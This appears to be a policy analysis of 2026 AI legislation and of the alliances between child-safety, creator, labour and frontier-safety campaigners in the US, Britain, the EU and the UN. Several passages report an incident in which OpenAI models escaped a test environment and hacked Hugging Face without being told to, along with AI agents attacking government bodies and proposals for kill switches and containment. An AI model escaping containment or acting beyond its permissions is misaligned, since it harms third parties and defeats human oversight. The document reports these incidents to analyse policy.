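| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (D) | Sen. Schiff (D) | Reps. Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) |
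| Status | Revised version released in November | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who would test models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main rule | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, require a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities and maintain a certain level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue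 emergency orders almost at once.

None of these provisions is specifically for children, performers or workers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions infrastructure, national security and public safety, but not chatbots or jobs. The liability clause could help a company whose systems a model had hacked, but the family of a teenager who talks to a chatbot might not count as a third party, because the teenager is the chatbot's user.

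The Great American AI Act, a June draft of a frontier bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, also addressed present harms. It included provisions on layoffs and, according to DLA Piper, borrowed from bipartisan bills on fraud, worker training and data center energy use. In July the sponsors introduced only what *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on GreaterWrong, calls the draft's "frontier-oversight core", and left the rest for other bills.

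Leicht feared that sponsors would cut frontier clauses from popular bills when votes ran short, but the sponsors of these bills kept the frontier clauses and dropped the popular ones. His prediction may still hold in the final bargaining before a bill passes, a stage none of these bills has reached. Unions also have no reason to lobby for a frontier bill that contains nothing for them.

Whistleblower protection ought to be the easiest provision for both groups to support. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two people whom such a law might cover. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, which later backed down. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns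 about children. OpenAI says it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

One clause for employees who report serious danger of any kind would cover both her and him, whereas a law limited to catastrophic risk would not have helped her and one limited to children's products would not have helped him. Such a clause is the best candidate for a joint demand, but the two camps have done surprisingly little together to promote it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and the September letter left the subject among the further measures.

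### Floor time in the House

Children's bills have gone further in Congress than frontier bills. By August the House had passed a package on children's digital safety, which Law360 says several senators called "toothless". Saxena found that, as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

That is only weak evidence of crowding out, because the children's bills had a head start of several years. The FRONTIER Act was eight weeks old at the time of Saxena's count. In late August one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee to take it up (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Stronger evidence would be a House leader saying that the children's package had dealt with AI for the year.

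Some legislators work on both present harms and frontier AI, which makes it less likely that laws on one will replace laws on the other. Senator Adam Schiff was the lead cosponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, a chatbot bill that Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act less than six months later.

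In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves, that this failed, and that it must not make the same mistake with frontier AI. Child-safety campaigners have talked about that failure for years, and here it helped make the case for a frontier bill without any of them having to lobby for one. But Schiff also writes that companies and workers in California have been telling him about an existential threat for years, so he may have been persuaded without the comparison.

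### Did the AI incidents create the opening?

The coalition did this work in a year when AI incidents alone gave Congress plenty of reasons to act. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. More incidents followed. If these incidents would have led to the same bills without the alliance, the alliance deserves little credit.

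| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The White House publishes a framework with protections for children and performers and no frontier regulator |
| April | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself |
| June | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft; Illinois legislators have approved SB 315 by the end of the month |
| July | News of the Hugging Face hack; members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day |
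| August | Subramanyam seeks new language on keeping models contained; a Senate committee advances four child-safety bills |
| September | State sponsors call for slower development; 20 organizations write to the Senate |
| October | The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee publishes a framework on catastrophic risk |
| November | Democrats win the midterms; Trahan revises her bill; Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline theirs |
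| December | Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act; the SAFE AI Act appears as a draft |

If coalition work created the opening, new bills should follow the coalition's campaigns, include provisions its members want, and come from legislators who had already worked with them. If incidents created the opening, the bills should follow news of those incidents and address the kind of failure involved.

The bills mostly address the kinds of incidents cited in support of them. Subramanyam wanted containment language because of the Hugging Face hack. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments", and Beyer also cited recent incidents. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill requiring developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Law360's *Proposed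 AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and that the sponsors cited the hack.

The kill switch is a useful example because lawmakers had been leaving it out of newer bills. It was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and CSIS found that none of the newer state bills it analyzed through June included one. A month later, two members of Congress from different parties proposed a national one. But their bill appeared within days of the news of the hack, so it was probably drafted beforehand. The hack may explain the bill's publicity better than its contents, since politicians tend to cite whatever is in the news.

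The incidents also came too late to explain the start of federal work. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join his bill, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), and Trahan has written that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities led her to join. The two sponsors had already spent weeks rewriting their draft when the hack became news. Illinois legislators had also approved their audits by then. That summer's incidents therefore had little or no influence on any of the three state laws from 2025 and 2026, though Mythos might have influenced the Illinois one.

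Mythos, which was a demonstration of what a new model could do rather than an accident, seems to have influenced the White House as well. In March the administration had proposed no frontier regulator. After Mythos, CSIS reports, it briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, and in June it set up a voluntary version. By December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. By the spring of 2026, parents had been campaigning against chatbots for well over a year and had won promises about children from this White House, but nothing comparable on frontier models.

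The coalition's influence is easier to see in how the bills treat state laws. Jacobs calls her bill "a floor – not a ceiling", the phrase that unions, parents and frontier-safety groups had used since the fights over preemption, and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to write its own safeguards. The midterms also contributed to the decision to leave room for state laws, but the incidents alone don't explain it, because a frightened Congress could just as well have wanted a single national law that overrode all others.

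The September letter is partly a product of the summer's incidents, which its signers cite. Common Sense Media might not have signed such a letter in March. The organizations were also joining a push that had already begun. A week before the letter, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. On the day of the letter, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging the House to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

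The sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California thought that events had overtaken those laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called the incidents a "warning shot". They asked the frontier companies to agree among themselves to develop AI more slowly, with outside verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not mention children, artists or workers.

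The incidents and Mythos probably did more than the alliance to put frontier bills on the agenda, while the alliance helped keep state laws out of the bargain. Cosponsor lists could test this. Researchers could look at members of Congress who had backed a chatbot or workplace bill before April 2026 but had shown no interest in frontier AI, and count how many have since cosponsored a frontier bill. If they did so no more often than similar members who had backed neither kind of bill, work on present harms did little to prepare them. A much higher rate would suggest that parents and unions had helped prepare them to act on frontier AI once the incidents occurred.

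## Does the alliance work outside the United States?

Parliament makes online safety and AI law for the whole of Britain, so there was no fight over preemption. British parents, artists and frontier-safety campaigners therefore faced no common threat like the 2025 ban on state AI laws, and mostly campaigned separately. Parents got a strong law and artists kept an existing one, but by December 2026 ministers were still refusing to introduce a frontier AI bill.

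### From Molly Russell to Grok

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. In September 2022 a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. The Online Safety Bill was already before Parliament, and Molly's father Ian and other bereaved parents used the finding to press for a stronger version. They also won a provision that helps coroners get a dead child's data from platforms. The bill became law in October 2023.

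The Online Safety Act makes platforms assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. But legislators wrote the act mainly for content that users share with each other or find by searching, and talking to a chatbot may involve neither.

That gap became embarrassing in early 2026, when people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualized fake images of women and children. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the scandal, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole", DW reported. To do this, ministers added a clause to a crime bill already in Parliament, which let them extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots later through regulations.

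Baroness Kidron, a film director who founded the children's group 5Rights, thought the clause was too weak. In the March debate, she objected that it did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She also said that when a chatbot entraps a child, the police have no perpetrator to pursue because they don't regard a chatbot as a person. The House of Lords then voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred its own approach, and in April the minister Sarah Jones told the Commons that general-purpose chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face action from Ofcom (Parallel Parliament).

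The crime bill became law on April 29. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists new offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The chatbot duties still depend on secondary legislation, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Much of what companion chatbots tell teenagers is legal, so rules on illegal content would miss many of the harms that American parents have sued over.

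### What Ofcom's powers could do about catastrophic risk

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's controls on frontier AI. The Online Safety Act already contains similar powers or duties for several of them, but only for online content. The table matches gaps from the list with the nearest power or duty in the act.

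| Missing for frontier AI | Nearest equivalent in the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| Legal power to get access to models | Ofcom can demand information from a platform |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Ofcom can require a report from an outside expert |
| Evidence of safety before release | Platforms must assess risks before making a significant change |
| Mandatory incident reports | Platforms must report child sexual abuse material to a police agency |
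| Power to stop deployment | Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to a service |

Three years after parents won these powers, the committee found that all five were still missing for frontier AI. That is fairly strong evidence that such powers do not automatically extend to catastrophic risk, though nothing technical prevents Parliament from copying them. The committee suggests a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would extend the basic idea of the Online Safety Act from platforms to the companies that build models.

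The two subjects may already overlap in British terrorism law. It forbids instruction in making biological weapons, so a chatbot that gave someone a recipe could arguably be producing illegal content. But the offence assumes that a person gives the instruction, the same difficulty Kidron raised about children. Rules on content would also do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's test environment and hacks another company.

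### ControlAI's campaign on extinction

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration.

ControlAI, a frontier-safety group, set out to revive it by warning of extinction, the message that did worst in the Social Change Lab's trial on British adults. In late 2024, about three advisers with no contacts in Parliament began writing to politicians and warning them about superintelligence in private meetings. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza and a co-author in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI, nearly half signed afterwards. ControlAI's British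 subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures.

Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and they argue that ControlAI should get more funding. Their judgment that it is highly cost-effective therefore deserves somewhat less weight, but the signatures are real. Warnings about extinction seem able to persuade legislators who have time to ask questions, even when they fail as short messages to the public. This fits Anton Leicht's view that specialists should handle rules for frontier AI, although he would probably have left out the warnings about extinction.

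Signing also required fairly little commitment. The signers asked the government to keep its promise but didn't name a bill. They also want different things from the statement. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign. She wants guardrails on superintelligence, but her definition of success also includes "serious and significant investment" in British AI.

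Some supporters have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 cosponsors proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large-scale loss of life. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also backs ControlAI's campaign, had proposed similar powers in the Lords.

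The government then moved partly in this direction. On October 12 it said it would explore using the cyber bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control, and would look at how to report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Days later it proposed a clause of its own. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and may be describing the broadest reading of it.

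ControlAI's allies had chosen the same bill seven months earlier, so they deserve some credit for the government's clause. But ministers had good reasons to act without ControlAI, because the escape of OpenAI's models became public in July and AI agents then attacked government bodies abroad. Ministers also did not adopt the shutdown power. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

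A general frontier law still looks unlikely. On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected one on the BBC, along with any legal requirement for independent testing of models before release. He fears that Britain would lose access to the best American models (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that found the ten gaps, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

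Research that Smith cites makes Reynolds's fear look reasonable but perhaps exaggerated. Companies released 7% of models later in Britain than in the United States, or not at all, and the figure for the European Union was 11%. Britain has no frontier law, so its 7% must have other causes. If the AI Act explained the whole difference, a law like it would delay or prevent about four more releases in every hundred. A stricter law could do more damage, and losing even one model could matter a lot if it was the best at finding security flaws.

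Ministers also hear far more from companies than from campaigners. According to Lgonza's post, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This imbalance matters more in Britain than it would in Washington because ministers usually control the majority in the Commons, and a hundred sympathetic backbenchers can do little if the government refuses to give a bill time.

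Public opinion is not the obstacle in Britain, where 85% of adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, according to *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. Large majorities also chose protection over economic opportunity on independent oversight, copyright and child safety. Of the ways the survey presented regulation, only describing it as a limit on billionaires' power united supporters of the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. That fits Alex McCoy's view that unaccountable owners are the common grievance behind different AI harms.

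Individual legislators connect the causes more than organizations do. In a December 2025 Commons debate, one MP asked in a single speech whether the Online Safety Act covered chatbots and whether an AI bill would require tests of frontier models (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kidron is a better example because she is listed as a supporter in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* and led the artists' fight over copyright in the Lords.

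### What British artists won

In December 2024 the government proposed to let developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. More than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of near silence in protest. Elton John, Paul McCartney and hundreds of others backed Kidron's attempt to make developers disclose what they had copied. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of her amendment to a data bill, and the Commons removed them. The bill became law in June 2025 without the amendment, and artists got only a promise of official reports on copyright and AI.

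Their larger victory was holding off the opt-out rule, which had still not become law in October 2026. That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that copyright made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He used this to argue against an AI bill, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

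Artists had kept a copyright law that protects their income, and Narayan, a minister, was presenting it as a ban on superintelligence. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A company can train on material that it owns or licenses, and one that copies without permission will probably be sued rather than prosecuted. Copyright also does little about models that companies train abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had illegally trained a model on its pictures in Britain, because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

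The copyright dispute probably also delayed general AI legislation. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the frontier bill by at least another year to write a larger one that also covered copyright. This is a clearer case of crowding out than anything in California's 2025 session, though ministers had already delayed the bill once for other reasons. By the end of 2026 Reynolds had a separate objection to a frontier law, so settling the copyright dispute would probably not have led to one.

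### Creators and safety groups in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers both causes. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also deal with systemic risks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models largely to self-regulation. Creators would have lost the rules on disclosure, and frontier-safety groups would have lost the rules on testing, so both wanted the proposal to fail, as did BEUC, the European consumer organization. These groups appear to have mostly lobbied for different articles rather than worked out joint demands.

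They had more to compete over in the code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that tells developers how they can comply. Its safety chapter requires companies to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders quit the drafting because it thought an earlier version neglected threats to reliable information.

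About 40 creators' organizations also complained that the final rules failed to protect their work. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. This let it accept what frontier-safety groups wanted while declining the copyright commitments. A separate deal might split an American coalition in the same way. But xAI still has to comply with European copyright rules, because the act is mandatory even though signing the code is optional.

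### Child protection at the United Nations

Around the time of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, more than 100 organizations issued a joint statement, coordinated by 5Rights, calling on governments to protect children from AI. Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children’s safety* reports that the statement makes ten recommendations. The first is that companies prove systems affecting children are safe before selling them. Other recommendations include bans on manipulative design, rights to redress, and oversight throughout a system's life.

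The statement's recommendations closest to frontier oversight are that systems be proven safe before sale and overseen throughout their lives. A government could use both to control dangerous models, but it would have to widen them, since the statement concerns systems that affect children and their rights. The statement also blames commercial incentives for unsafe systems, as frontier-safety groups do.

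The recommendations do not seem to have entered an international text. The Dialogue produces a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires countries that ratify it to assess risks, take account of children's needs and consider whether some uses call for a ban, but it predates the statement by almost two years.

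The Pro-Human AI Coalition is trying a different approach. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, and it includes more than 50 organizations on four continents, among them Americans for Responsible Innovation and AI Safety Asia. One of its five projects is to coordinate strategies for "pro-human AI" with middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China. That goal could include frontier standards, but it is too general to count as a demand for them. The coalition has not announced an agreement with any government.

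Britain may soon offer both coalitions a better opportunity. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to develop a global AI code. The Commons committee is also collecting evidence on an international convention on AI safety and security. The coalitions could reasonably make a joint demand for a clause that requires proof of safety before release and covers both children and catastrophic risk.

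### Does a single regulator change the answer?

Britain has one main regulator for online safety, but none for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share, but it cannot order the companies to do anything. The cyber bill, which comes closest to frontier oversight, relies on about a dozen regulators for different industries.

National lawmaking helped Britain act quickly on chatbots. Ministers proposed their new power in March 2026 and had it in law by the end of April, while the Kids Online Safety Act has been stuck in Congress for years. But the same ministers could also refuse a frontier bill, and campaigners had nowhere else to take it. American frontier-safety groups that failed in Congress could still win laws in California, New York and Illinois.

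The European Union is a better test because the Commission's AI Office oversees both training-data disclosure and systemic risk. Legislators gave it both jobs from the start, so frontier-safety groups benefit from the office without needing musicians to lobby for them. A single regulator can therefore make an alliance less necessary, but only after someone has persuaded the legislature to include catastrophic risk. In Britain, the campaign for children did not persuade Parliament to include it. The coming chatbot regulations are another chance to do so. If they require companies to assess whether a model would teach someone to make a biological weapon, Ofcom will have its first real role in frontier oversight.
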